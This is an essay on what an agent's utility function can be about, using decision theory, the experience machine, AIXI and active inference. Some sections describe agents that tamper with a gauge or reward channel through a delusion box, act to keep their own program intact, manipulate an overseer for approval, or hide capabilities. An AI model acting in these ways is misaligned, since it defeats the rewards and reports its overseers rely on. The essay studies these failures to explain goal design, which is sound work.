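# What an agent can care about: the objects of goals in formal theories of agency

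## Agents, goals and the question of scope

In decision theory, economics and artificial intelligence, an agent is something that takes in information about its situation and acts in pursuit of goals. People are the usual example, but theorists apply the same mathematics to animals, firms and machines. A formal theory of agency represents the agent's goals by a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The standard advice is to choose the option with the highest average utility.

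Theorists disagree about what an outcome is. Some define goals only over what the agent perceives. Others define them over the state of the physical world, the truth of propositions, the running of computer programs, or the structures of pure mathematics. This choice determines how far a goal can extend, including whether an agent can coherently want things to go well for people born after its death, or in a place it will never hear from.

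### The standard model

The commonly used model separates the agent from the world and has them take turns. In the version given in *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), time runs in N steps. At step t, the world is in a hidden state zₜ. The agent receives a noisy, partial observation xₜ of that state and chooses an action aₜ. The world then moves to a new state zₜ₊₁, which depends on zₜ, aₜ and chance. For a drone that delivers pizza, the hidden state includes the drone's true position and what lies beneath it, the observation is a camera image, and one possible action is to release the box.

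The agent's history, hₜ = (x₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, xₜ), is everything it has observed and done up to step t. Its policy π gives the probability π(a | h) of each action a after every history h. Its world-model is its account of which hidden states z there are and how they behave. It consists of a starting distribution p(z₁), a rule T(z′ | z, a) for how states change after an action, and a rule p(x | z) for what observations they produce. The real world may not follow these rules.

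A complete run of the process, hidden states included, is a trajectory τ = (z₁, x₁, a₁, …, z_N, x_N, a_N). Given a policy, the world-model assigns each trajectory a probability, which is the product of the chances of its steps:

Q(τ | π) = p(z₁) · ∏ₜ p(xₜ | zₜ) π(aₜ | hₜ) · ∏ₜ T(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ)

(The second product stops one step early, because no state follows the last action.) The utility function u gives each trajectory a number, and the expected utility of a policy is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability:

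EU(π) = Σ_τ Q(τ | π) u(τ)

An ideal agent follows a policy for which this sum is as large as possible.

Suppose the drone's utility is 1 for a pizza on the customer's driveway, 0 for a pizza brought home and −20 for a pizza on a highway. If the drone assigns probability 0.9 to being above the driveway and 0.1 to being above a highway, releasing the box has expected utility 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, so it should fly home. If the probability of the driveway is 0.99, the expected utility is 0.99 − 0.2 = 0.79, so it should release the box. The goal is the same in both cases, and only the drone's belief differs. Levine also separates goals from beliefs. One drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal, and a drone with a perfectly friendly goal will still set the pizza down in traffic if its map labels a highway as the destination.

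The function u takes the whole trajectory as its input, including hidden states. A modeller can choose a u that depends only on the observations, which gives a convincing picture of a pizza on a doorstep the same value as a real pizza. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, hold that if an agent receives only a stream of observations, its wants must be about steering that stream. But a modeller can also choose a u that depends on parts of the hidden state that never affect any observation. The set of objects to which u assigns numbers is its domain, and expected utility is calculated in the same way for either domain.

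### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem leaves open

Theorists usually justify attributing a utility function to an agent by citing a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. The theorem does not settle what the function is about.

Take a finite set Ω of outcomes. A lottery is a probability distribution over Ω, and L ≽ M means that the agent likes lottery L at least as much as lottery M. The theorem has four conditions, or axioms:

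- Completeness: for any two lotteries, L ≽ M or M ≽ L (or both).
- Transitivity: if K ≽ L and L ≽ M, then K ≽ M.
- Continuity: if K ≽ L ≽ M, then some mixture of K and M is exactly as good as L.
- Independence: if L ≽ M, then mixing each of them with a third lottery K, in the same proportion, leaves the order as it was.

An agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a function u from Ω to the real numbers such that

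L ≽ M exactly when Σ L(ω)u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)u(ω),

where both sums run over the outcomes ω in Ω. The function is unique except for its zero and its unit: au + b, with a greater than 0, does the same job as u.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses an example to show how utilities are derived from preferences. Someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. She is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have a utility of 3/4. If Amsterdam has a utility of 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok must have a utility of 4. Both scales represent the same preferences. Abel and Ho therefore hold that a single utility value, such as 4.3, has meaning only as part of a function that represents an order of preference.

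The theorist chooses the set Ω before stating any axioms. If Ω is the set of films that the drone's camera might record, the theorem yields a utility function over films; if Ω is the set of possible flights, including whatever happens out of the camera's view, the theorem yields a utility function over flights. The axioms constrain the pattern of the agent's rankings but do not restrict what it ranks. So no argument from these axioms alone can show that a coherent agent cares about its own experiences, or that it cares about the world that causes them.

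The choice of Ω also matters because whether an agent counts as coherent can depend on what the theorist allows it to care about. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a set of lecture notes on decision theory, gives the example of Emily, who is undecided between a red mug and a blue one and takes the red one more or less arbitrarily. Someone then offers her £1 to swap it for the blue one, and she declines. If outcomes consist only of mugs and money, no utility function fits her behaviour, because the extra pound should be decisive if the mugs are equally good, and the first choice should have been easy if the red mug is better. If outcomes also record whether she has given up something she already owned, a utility function can fit her behaviour.

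This remedy is a little too permissive because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a theorist who may redescribe outcomes at will can reconcile almost any behaviour with the axioms, which then no longer exclude anything. Some philosophers respond by restricting which differences between outcomes an agent may reasonably care about. Others stop treating the theory as a test of rationality and use it to organise a description of someone's beliefs and desires. In both cases, an account of what the agent cares about has to come from outside the theorem.

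### What there is to care about

Something is a concern of an agent if how it turns out affects how good an outcome is by the agent's own goals. Possible concerns range from things very close to the agent to things far away from it.

The closest things an agent can care about are its own experiences. A person with a headache wants the pain to stop, usually for its own sake. The agent's surroundings come next. Someone planning a picnic wants the weather to stay dry tomorrow, and this goal is about the weather, not anyone's sensations.

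Goals can extend further, to physical things that the agent will never observe and some that it could never affect. A soldier who chooses a painful death to save her comrades wants them to go on living, though she will not be there to see it. Someone else might hope that any creatures in a galaxy too remote for its light ever to arrive here live without great suffering, though nobody here can do anything to help them.

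Other possible worlds are stranger objects of concern. A gambler who has just watched a coin land tails might still care how people fare in the world where it landed heads. Finally, an agent can care about abstract objects, such as programs and numbers. A mathematician might want it to be true that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, or that a certain program, which no machine will ever run, would eventually halt. This is different from wanting to find a proof, since a proof on paper is an ordinary thing in the mathematician's surroundings. The wish about the primes is odder because the claim is either true in every possible world or true in none, so it is hard to say what outcome the mathematician hopes to avoid.

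In decision theory, utility measures whatever moves an agent, and pleasure is one candidate among many. Psychological hedonism is the view that people are ultimately moved only by their own pleasure and pain. If it were true, everything on the list would reduce to the first entry, and the soldier would really want the warm thought of having saved her friends. But as *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out, hedonism is at most a contingent fact about human beings. One can easily imagine an agent who knowingly gives up her own good for someone else's. A general theory of agency has to be able to describe her, so it can't equate utility with pleasure.

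David Hume went further and held that basic desires, the ones a person does not hold for the sake of something else, are not subject to evidence or argument. On this view, a person whose ultimate goal is the happiness of a distant stranger makes no mistake of reason. If Hume is right, reason alone cannot rule out any ultimate goal. But his own examples (a scratched finger, a stranger's unease, the destruction of the world) are all events in the physical world, so it would take a separate argument to show that a concern with numbers, or with a world that never came about, makes sense.

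### Caring, knowing and affecting

Part of the resistance to remote concerns comes from confusing three relations that an agent can have to a thing: caring about it, knowing about it, and being able to affect it. In ordinary life, an agent often has some of these relations to a thing without the others. A woman may care whether her grandfather died in pain and know from a letter that he did, but be unable to do anything about it. She may also know which of two identical cups is on the left of her shelf and be able to switch them, but not care which is where. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of whether the number of stars is even, which most people cannot find out, cannot change and do not care about.

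The standard model can express the difference exactly. Split the hidden state into two parts, v and w. Suppose that no action changes w, either directly or by way of v, and that the observations carry no information about w. The agent can then neither learn about w nor affect it. Its utility function may depend on w all the same. If the two contributions simply add, so that u(τ) = f(v) + g(w), then

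EU(π) = E[f(v) | π] + E[g(w)]

and the last term is the same for every policy. The agent cares about w, and its caring never alters a single choice. Someone who watches only what it does could not tell it from an agent with no interest in w.

Contributions to utility do not always add, though. Suppose a woman writing her will wants her house to go to her nephew if he is honest and to a charity if he is not. She cannot change his character and will never learn whether he is honest. Say her utility is 1 if the house goes to an honest nephew, −1 if it goes to a dishonest one and 0 if it goes to the charity. If she thinks he is honest with probability p, leaving him the house has expected utility p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so she should do it when p is above one half. Caring about something an agent cannot affect can therefore still change what the agent should do.

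In this model, the agent's only influence is the effect of its action aₜ on the next hidden state. This is characteristic of a Cartesian agent, which theorists model as separate from its environment and connected to it only through observations and actions. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant illustrate the idea with Alexei, who plays a video game that he sees only on the screen and affects only through the controller. Theorists model an embedded agent as part of the world it reasons about and acts on. Demski and Garrabrant's example is Emmy, who is playing real life. She is smaller than her environment and made of the same kind of parts, and her own choice is one of the facts about it. Alexei is much easier to treat mathematically, but his model of the world does not include him.

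### Four questions for a theory of goals

A theory that attributes a goal to an agent has to answer four questions, and answering one does not answer the others.

1. What kind of object does the goal score?
2. What ties the goal to that object?
3. How does a decision bear on the object?
4. What would show that the agent has this goal and not another?

The domain of an agent's utility function determines what kind of object its goal is about. For example, a delivery drone's utility function could score camera images or deliveries. Both lead to the same behavior when the camera accurately shows what was delivered, but they lead to different behavior once someone can tape a photograph of a delivered package over the lens.

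Tying a goal to its object is hard because an agent computes with its world-model, not with the world itself. The drone's software has a variable for the destination, and something must make that variable stand for a particular driveway rather than for the map entry or the patch of highway that the map wrongly marks. *Values*, a reference page on agent foundations (the field that tries to define agency mathematically), adds that learning can make this problem worse, because when an agent replaces its world-model with a better one, the variables in its goal may have no counterpart in the new model.

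The way a decision bears on its object matters because calculating expected utility requires the probability of each outcome, supposing that the agent acts in a given way. Theorists disagree about how to interpret that supposition. Evidential decision theory uses the ordinary conditional probability of the outcome given the act, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains. Causal decision theory considers what the act would bring about. The two readings rarely differ when the object is pizza. A harder case is that of two robots that run the same source code and have had the same experiences. *Embedded Agency* leaves open whether one of them should choose as though it controlled both, even when no signal passes between them. A number is harder still, because no action has any causal effect on it.

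It is hard to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour because behaviour depends on both beliefs and goals. A drone that lowers a pizza into traffic may have a benign goal and an inaccurate map, or a malicious goal and an accurate map. Levine reports that, without further assumptions, the same behaviour is compatible with many pairings of a world-model with a goal. Some of these pairings are uninformative. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026), any variable in a causal model qualifies as an agent if its utility function is allowed to be constant, giving every outcome the same score. Such a description cannot be proved false because it makes no substantive predictions.

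Evidence of how much an agent values something is even harder to get when the object is remote. To measure how much someone values peace in Syria by von Neumann and Morgenstern's method, one would have to know how she would choose between peace for certain and a lottery with a 1/4 chance of peace and a 3/4 chance of being able to play the piano. Nobody can offer her that choice. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that if she believed she faced it, her beliefs about the world would already be very different from her current ones.

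## Must an agent care only about its own observations?

The standard model allows a utility function that depends on hidden states. According to an old argument, no real agent could have one. Peter de Blanc set out this argument in a 2009 blog post, *The Domain of Your Utility Function*, in order to refute it. The outside world can influence a person's decisions only through her state of mind, so if two different worlds would leave her in exactly the same state of mind, she will decide the same thing in both. Her utility function, the argument continues, must therefore take states of mind as its input, and when she chooses between outcomes, she can only be choosing between experiences she expects to have. If she says she would die to save other people, a defender of the argument will reply that she expects enough satisfaction in her last moments to outweigh the rest of her life.

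The premise is true. Her mind screens off the world from her decision, meaning that someone who knew her state of mind could not predict her choice any better by also learning the state of the world. The same is true in the standard model, where the policy π(aₜ | hₜ) takes only the history as input, so once hₜ is fixed, the probability of each action does not depend on the hidden state zₜ.

The conclusion does not follow from this. An agent calculates expected utility inside its present mind, but each future it imagines contains many things besides its own later mind. A utility function that measures pleasure minus pain depends only on that later mind. Another function could count how many people are alive in the imagined future, or how many of them have ice cream cones, and preferences based on it would satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms just as well. De Blanc attributes the error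 to confusing the mind that does the calculating with the later minds it imagines.

The formula for expected utility keeps the two apart. For an agent that has already seen the history h,

EU(π | h) = Σ_τ Q(τ | h, π) u(τ)

The agent's present state of mind enters through h, which determines how probable the agent considers each future τ. The utility function u applies to τ, and h does not restrict which parts of τ the function can depend on.

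One commenter objected that an agent could still care only about how many paperclips appear in its field of vision, and that this would be a coherent goal. The commenter is right, but the point is consistent with de Blanc's reply, which refutes the claim that every agent must care only about its own observations.

### When experience and the world come apart

Another commenter on the post offered a case to show that people are not like this either. A man's best friend is dying. Pill A will cure the friend but leave the man convinced for life that his friend died. Pill B will let the friend die, but the man will believe that he recovered and moved far away, and will occasionally hallucinate pleasant conversations with him. An agent that scores only its own later experiences should choose Pill B, but the commenter expects people to choose Pill A.

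A defender of the argument can reply that the man, at the moment of choosing, takes pleasure in being the sort of person who saves his friend, or that he could not bear to find out that he isn't. This reply moves the relevant experience from the future to the present, and that experience would have to outweigh decades of grief. It also doesn't explain why the thought of choosing Pill B would horrify him. The obvious reason is that he cares whether his friend lives.

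The best-known case of this kind comes from Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, a passage of his book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. In it, neuropsychologists can stimulate a person's brain through electrodes so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend while she floats in a tank. Nozick asks whether she should plug in for life. In his 1989 version, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, she will not remember having plugged in, and everybody else has the same option, so she need not stay out to help them. If she cares only about her experiences, she seems to have no reason to refuse.

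Nozick thinks people would refuse. His first reason, which Hauptli (2013) reports in *Lecture Supplement on Robert Nozick's "The Experience Machine"*, is that people want to do certain things and not just have the experience of doing them. Another, which the University of Notre Dame's *The Experience Machine* quotes, is that life in the machine involves no contact with any reality deeper than what people can construct. Both reasons concern a relation between the person and the world, which a description of her experiences alone would leave out.

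When Weijers put the 1974 scenario to participants in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2014), 84% declined to plug in. In a study by Hindriks and Douven, which used a shorter version, 71% declined. These figures probably overstate how many people care about reality for its own sake. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 34% of those who refused in Weijers's study rejected some stipulation of the story. Some, for example, worried that the machine would break down, and someone with that worry may be thinking only of her future experiences. Weijers also argues that status quo bias, a preference for one's current situation, distorts the answers.

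Philosophers mostly use the machine to attack theories of well-being on which nothing is good or bad for a person except how her life feels from the inside. The biases matter a lot to that argument because it infers what is really valuable from what most people value. They matter much less to what the domain of a utility function can include, because that question requires only that someone could accept every stipulation of the story and still refuse the machine without contradicting herself. Psychological hedonists would have to attribute the refusal to an unconscious desire for pleasure, which the Encyclopedia regards as unproven.

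### The lamp and the gauge

An example shows how the two kinds of goal lead to different choices. A lamp is off, and an agent can see it only through a gauge, which reads "on" when the lamp is on and "off" when it is off. The agent can try to repair the lamp, which works with probability 0.9, or alter the gauge so that it is certain to read "on" while the lamp stays off.

Suppose first that utility is 1 if the gauge reads "on" and 0 otherwise. Repairing the lamp has expected utility 0.9 and altering the gauge has expected utility 1, so the agent should alter the gauge. Now suppose that utility is 1 if the lamp is on and 0 otherwise. Repairing still has expected utility 0.9, but altering the gauge has expected utility 0, so the agent should repair the lamp.

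The two agents have the same world-model, evidence and options, and both make their decisions entirely internally. The second agent knows that it would see the gauge read "on" if it altered the gauge, but it scores that future 0 because the lamp is off in it.

### What is true in the argument

A commenter on de Blanc's post makes a better objection. An agent's only information about the world comes from its senses, so it has to reconstruct the state of the world from its perceptions before it can apply a utility function about the world. The whole procedure takes perceptions as input and outputs a number. The commenter argues that any utility function about the world that an agent can actually calculate is therefore already a function of its perceptions.

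This is nearly a theorem. Let h now be a complete history (x₁, a₁, …, x_N, a_N), and let z stand for the whole sequence of hidden states, so that a trajectory is a pair (z, h). The probability of a trajectory is then a product of two factors:

Q(z, h | π) = M(z, h) · Π(h)

M(z, h) = p(z₁) · ∏ₜ p(xₜ | zₜ) · ∏ₜ T(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ)

Π(h) = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | hₜ)

The first factor comes from the world-model and the second from the policy. Because the policy sees only the history, Π(h) contains no hidden states. It therefore cancels from the probability of the hidden states given the history:

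Q(z | h, π) = M(z, h) Π(h) / Σ_z′ M(z′, h) Π(h) = M(z, h) / Σ_z′ M(z′, h)

So what an observer should believe about the world after seeing h does not depend on which policy led there. Levine makes the same point about an agent's belief about the current state, and gives the reason: the actions are already part of the history. It is now possible to define the expected utility of the world given the history,

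W(h) = Σ_z Q(z | h) u(z, h)

and this is a function of h alone. By the law of total expectation, averaging first over the hidden states and then over the histories gives the same result as averaging over everything at once:

EU(π) = Σ_h Q(h | π) · Σ_z Q(z | h) u(z, h) = Σ_h Q(h | π) W(h)

Every policy has exactly the same expected utility under W as under u, so the two functions rank all policies in the same way. (The world-model rules some histories out under every policy. W can take any value on those, since they never contribute to the sum.)

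Planning algorithms rely on a one-step version of this. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, presents the usual method, which replaces the history with a belief b that gives the probability b(s) of each hidden state s given that history. The reward for taking action a is then R(b, a) = Σ_s b(s) R(s, a). This formula turns a reward that depends on the state of the world into one that depends only on what the agent believes and does.

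The theorem is weaker than the original argument's conclusion, because h has to include the agent's actions. In the lamp example, the right values are W(repair, "on") = 1, W(repair, "off") = 0 and W(alter, "on") = 0. The reading "on" gets a different score depending on what the agent did to produce it.

No function V of the reading alone could do this job. Add a third option, leaving everything as it is, so that the gauge reads "off" and the lamp stays off. An agent that cares about the lamp is indifferent between altering the gauge and doing nothing, which requires V("on") = V("off"). But then repairing the lamp is no better than either. (With only the first two options there is a function that works, V("on") = 0 and V("off") = 9, which gives the repair 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 and the alteration 0. It recommends the repair for the sake of the cases where the repair fails.)

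A complete history also differs from a state of mind. Someone who takes Pill B will later have only happy beliefs about his friend, but his history still contains the act of taking the pill, and W gives that history a low score. The same is true of another test from the comments, whether someone would kill for $100 if he could then have the memory erased. So the theorem does not imply that people care only about how their lives will feel.

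W also depends on the world-model used to calculate it. Suppose the agent replaces its world-model with one in which the repair kit tends to jam the gauge, so that after a repair the gauge still reads "on" nine times in ten but the lamp is on in only half of those cases. It could also call an electrician, who succeeds with probability 0.8 and leaves the gauge accurate. An agent with the original utility function u now rates the repair at 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and the electrician at 0.8, so it calls the electrician. An agent that kept the old W as its goal would still give a score of 1 to the history in which it repairs the lamp and sees "on". It would rate the repair at 0.9 and the electrician at 0.8, so it would keep choosing the repair.

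Ordinary learning need not cause this trouble. Levine notes that an agent unsure of how the world works can treat the unknown rules as further parts of the hidden state, and in that case W already takes account of everything the agent might find out about them. It goes wrong when the agent adopts a world-model that its old one did not include as a possibility. To get a new W it then needs u, so u is the better description of its goal. (An agent that learns its world-model as it goes, and may be able to deceive its own sensors, raises further problems.)

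### A wider range of goals

The lamp example has only two kinds of goal, one about the world and one about observations. Cartesian world models allow more. Such a model has four sets: environmental states E, observations O, internal states of the agent I, and actions A. Three functions connect them. When the agent acts, *execute* gives the next environmental state, *observe* gives the resulting observation, and *orient* gives the agent's next internal state based on that observation and its previous internal state. The agent supplies a fourth function, *decide*, which maps its internal state to an action.

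A utility function can depend on any of the four sets:

- Environment. An agent that works through a computer terminal might have a utility equal to the number of paperclips that exist. It will never see most of them.
- Observations. The agent that wants the gauge to read "on" belongs here. Virtual reality could give an agent like this everything it wants.
- Internal states. An agent that wants to be in a certain state of mind could get there by putting wires in its own brain, and need not bother with its senses at all.
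- Actions. The simplest example is a robot with no sensors and no memory whose utility is 1 if it twitches now and 0 if it does anything else. It twitches, and what happens afterwards makes no difference to it.

De Blanc's post does not distinguish the second type from the third. He defines a perception-determined utility function as one that depends only on the signals a mind receives from the world, but his example is pleasure minus pain, which depends on internal states. A drug that produces contentment without changing the agent's observations would appeal to an agent of the third type, but an agent of the second type would be indifferent to it.

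Many agents have goals of more than one type. Someone who wants to do as much good as possible but refuses to lie cares about both the environment and her own actions. Someone who wants the world to go well and to be happy herself cares about the environment and her internal states. A question-answering system values different answers to different questions, so its utility depends on its internal state and its action together. Weakness of will may mix three types, if a person pursues outcomes in some moods and acts out of habit in others.

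In this framework the agent adds up utility step by step, whereas W scores a whole history at once. Suppose an agent alters the gauge at nine o'clock and the gauge reads "on" at noon. A utility function that depends only on the observation and action at noon would score that reading as if the gauge had not been altered. For the reading to count as worthless, the agent's internal state has to record what it did at nine, and the utility function has to depend on that record.

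Another class of agents assigns utility to one of the functions in the model. An agent that assigns utility to *decide*, its own decision function, considers every possible function from internal states to actions, finds the one with the highest utility, and takes the action that function gives for its current state.

Two agents that both want a human overseer's approval show why someone might want an agent to care about its own decision function. The first chooses the action that will get the most approval, so it has a reason to manipulate the overseer, perhaps by persuading her that it is conscious and deserves a reward. The second adopts the decision function she would approve of most. She would disapprove of a function that openly manipulates her, so this agent avoids part of the problem, but a function that merely looks safe might still win her approval.

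If such an agent's goal is for *decide* to resemble some ideal function, its utility function usually has to specify how much each possible input counts, and the natural choice is to weight each input by how often it will come up. But people ask easy questions of a system that seems able to answer only easy ones, so the agent could improve its score by hiding what it can do.

An agent of this class behaves exactly like an ordinary agent that cares only about the current step. Let *decide\** be the first agent's best decision function, and give the second agent a utility of 1 for taking the action *decide\**(i) when it is in internal state i, and 0 for any other action. The two will always act the same way, and differ only in how they choose their actions. The distinction also depends on the boundary between agent and environment. If an agent comes to regard its decision function as part of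 the physical world, its goal becomes a goal about the environment.

### Goals as probability distributions

Active inference is a theory of perception and action from neuroscience in which an agent's goal usually does concern its observations. Levine writes the goal as a probability distribution g over observations, with high probability for the ones that the agent wants. The agent then looks for a policy with a low expected free energy:

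F(π) = −Σₜ E[log g(xₜ)] − Σₜ I(zₜ; xₜ)

The first sum is large when the agent expects observations to which g gives little probability. An animal whose g is concentrated on a body temperature of 37°C will find the cold surprising in this sense, and will act to get warm. I(zₜ; xₜ) is the mutual information between the hidden state and the observation, which measures how much the agent expects to learn about the state from what it observes.

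Without the second sum, this would be an ordinary case of expected utility. Setting u(τ) = Σₜ log g(xₜ) makes the first sum equal to −EU(π), and Levine points out that any bounded utility function on observations has this form, up to an added constant. The second sum, the information term, gives the agent a direct interest in finding things out, which might seem to connect its goal to the world that produces its observations.

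The lamp example shows that it does not. Suppose g gives "on" a probability of 0.99. Using natural logarithms, repairing the lamp scores 0.47 − 0.33 = 0.14 and altering the gauge scores 0.01. Lower scores are better, so the agent alters the gauge. If g gives "on" a probability of only 0.9, the repair scores 0 and the alteration about 0.11, so the agent repairs the lamp. (The switch comes at about 0.96.) The repair does well only because it makes the gauge read "on" nine times in ten, which matches g exactly, and because the reading is informative. Suppose the agent could instead connect the gauge to a random device that shows "on" with probability 0.9. If the hidden state includes the device's setting, the reading is just as informative and this option also scores 0. The agent would then be indifferent between repairing the lamp and leaving it dark with a random gauge, so the milder preference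 has not made it care about the lamp.

Wei gives another explanation of the information term. The usual form of expected free energy evaluates a fixed sequence of actions, as though the agent could not update its beliefs along the way. This undervalues gathering information before acting, and a bonus for information partly corrects the error. Wei proves, under fairly strong assumptions, that the bonus tightens the bound on how far the agent falls short of the best policy. The sharper the distribution g, the less the bonus counts relative to the goal. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) finds that, in the limit of infinitely sharp preferences, with exact inference and known dynamics, the standard method maximises reward only one step ahead, while a recursive version does so over any finite number of steps.

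On that basis, *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* predicts that the recursive version will do far better on most tasks where the aim is reward.

Active inference can define an agent's goals over states instead of observations. In *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025), the goal is a distribution over observations when the agent sees only part of the world, and a distribution over states when it sees everything. As *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) explains, one reason to use observations is that a designer then needs only snapshots of the environment in the right condition, although such goals are hard to match when the observations are as complex as camera images. The designer can also use the snapshots to infer which states the agent should prefer.

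Goals over states and goals over observations are not always interchangeable, however. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (Champion, Bowman and colleagues, 2024) considers an agent whose goal covers both together, and whose preferred observations are the ones that its preferred states would naturally produce. If the matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state, the preferred distribution over observations, C_o, and the preferred distribution over states, C_s, must satisfy C_o = A C_s. In the paper's example, there are two states and two observations, and the observation matches the state 60% of the time. If the agent wants the first observation with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2, the only solution is C_s = (2, −1), which is not a probability distribution. Suppose the states are a lamp being on or off, and the observations are the readings of a gauge.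 Even if the lamp were always on, the gauge would read "on" only 60% of the time, so an agent that wanted to see "on" 80% of the time would have to change the gauge.

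## Goals about a world the agent has to learn

In the examples so far, the agent already had a world-model. The drone knew which states it could be in, and the agent with the lamp knew exactly what altering the gauge would do. An agent without such a model has to learn what the world contains from its observations, and its designer has to define its goal before it has learned this. The theory of such agents starts from AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate, but its goal concerns only a number in its own observations. Several later proposals try to give such an agent a goal about the environment itself.

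### AIXI

At step k, AIXI takes an action aₖ and then receives an observation xₖ, part of which is a number rₖ called the reward. This continues until step m. AIXI chooses its action by the rule

aₖ = argmax_{aₖ} Σ_{xₖ} … max_{a_m} Σ_{x_m} (rₖ + … + r_m) · Σ_{q : U(q, a₁…a_m) = x₁…x_m} 2^{−ℓ(q)}

In the formula, U is a universal computer, one that can run any program. Each program q is a hypothesis about the environment and takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations. The last sum includes only the programs that output exactly x₁…x_m when given the actions a₁…a_m. A program of ℓ(q) bits has weight 2^{−ℓ(q)}, so each extra bit halves its weight. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) explains that this sum extends Ray Solomonoff's universal method of prediction to an agent that also acts.

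The bracket contains the total reward still to come. The sums in front of it average over the observations the environment might send, and the maxima that alternate with them select AIXI's best action in response to each one. Finally, argmax picks the action with the highest result.

Suppose only two programs fit everything AIXI has seen, one of 100 bits and one of 103. The shorter program has 8 times the weight of the longer one, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 8/9 and 1/9. Suppose also that the shorter program outputs a reward of 1 for pulling the left lever and 0 for the right, and the longer program does the reverse. The left lever then has an expected reward of 8/9 on the next step. One pull will also show which program is wrong, and AIXI will ignore that program from then on.

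According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights, though another agent may do better in a particular environment. The guarantee depends heavily on the weights. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a "dogmatic prior", under which the agent is nearly certain that it will get zero reward forever if it departs from some arbitrary policy. An agent with this prior may never depart from the policy, and so never find out that its belief was wrong. AIXI is also incomputable. According to *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), it is only limit-computable, meaning a program could produce guesses that eventually settle on the right answer but could not determine when they had settled.

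Some of the programs AIXI considers simulate whole worlds, with lamps and people in them. But the goal in the formula depends only on the rewards rₖ, which are part of the observation, so it doesn't refer to anything in those worlds.

### The delusion box

An agent that cares only about its reward has a reason to take control of whatever delivers the reward. *Delusion Box*, a short reference article, credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with an early argument that AIXI would do this and ignore what its users were trying to train it to do. Ring and Orseau formalized this in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They place a "delusion box" between the agent and an inner environment. Each action consists of an ordinary action and a program d for the box. When the inner environment outputs x′, the agent receives d(x′). The box initially passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can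 reprogram it to output anything.

Ring and Orseau compare four agents that learn and plan as AIXI does but have different goals. The reinforcement-learning agent, of which AIXI is a special case, has a utility equal to its latest reward, which is between 0 and 1. Suppose this agent gives probability P to the existence of a box that can output a reward of 1 every time, and expects an average reward of r̄ if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P, and leaving it alone is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), so the agent will use the box once P is greater than 1/(2 − r̄). If r̄ is 0.5, this threshold is 2/3, and exploration can raise P above it.

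The goal-seeking agent gets a one-time utility of 1 when its observations show that it has reached some goal, and each step of delay halves this utility. If it can fake the necessary observations in 3 steps but would need 10 to produce them honestly, it will use the box if P exceeds 2^{3−10}, or 1/128.

The prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It can make every prediction easy by programming the box to output something monotonous. It makes fewer mistakes learning that the box exists than learning how the rest of the environment works, so it can use the box before it has become good at predicting anything else.

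Only the knowledge-seeking agent behaves as its designers would expect. Its utility is −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the total weight of the programs that fit its history, so it seeks observations that rule programs out. The output of a box it programmed itself can't help it distinguish between programs that contain the same box but different inner environments. Ring and Orseau conclude that the optimal version of this agent will not consistently use the box. But its goal is very specific, and any unpredictable input lowers ρ(h), so noise from an untuned radio would satisfy it at least as well as observations from a physics laboratory.

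Ring and Orseau present these results as arguments, not complete proofs. They also point out that the reinforcement-learning agent has to falsify only its reward and can keep observing the world, while the other two agents that use the box, the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents, have to overwrite their other observations and so can no longer observe it.

The reinforcement-learning agent has a reason to keep observing its environment once the environment can rewrite its program. Ring and Orseau consider a simple case in which the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" program that makes the box output 0 forever. If the agent sets the box to give a reward of 1, it gets full reward exactly as long as its program stays intact. The optimal agent therefore behaves like one whose only goal is to survive.

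Later work separates several ways a reward can go wrong. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes changing the function that computes the reward from changing that function's inputs, and proposes design principles against both. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* describes a problem that can arise without the agent intending to cheat. If a faulty sensor reports the maximum reward in a state where the true reward is small, an ordinary learner will come to prefer that state.

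### Utility that the agent computes for itself

*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) removes the reward signal. Its observation-utility agent has a function U that assigns a number to each complete history of actions and observations, and it chooses the action with the highest expected U. AIXI counts a reward of 1 as 1 whatever caused it, whereas an observation-utility agent evaluates each possible future with its own U, which can give a low score to a future in which the agent has tampered with its sensors. The function W in the lamp example, which scored "on" as 1 after a repair and 0 after an alteration, would be a suitable U.

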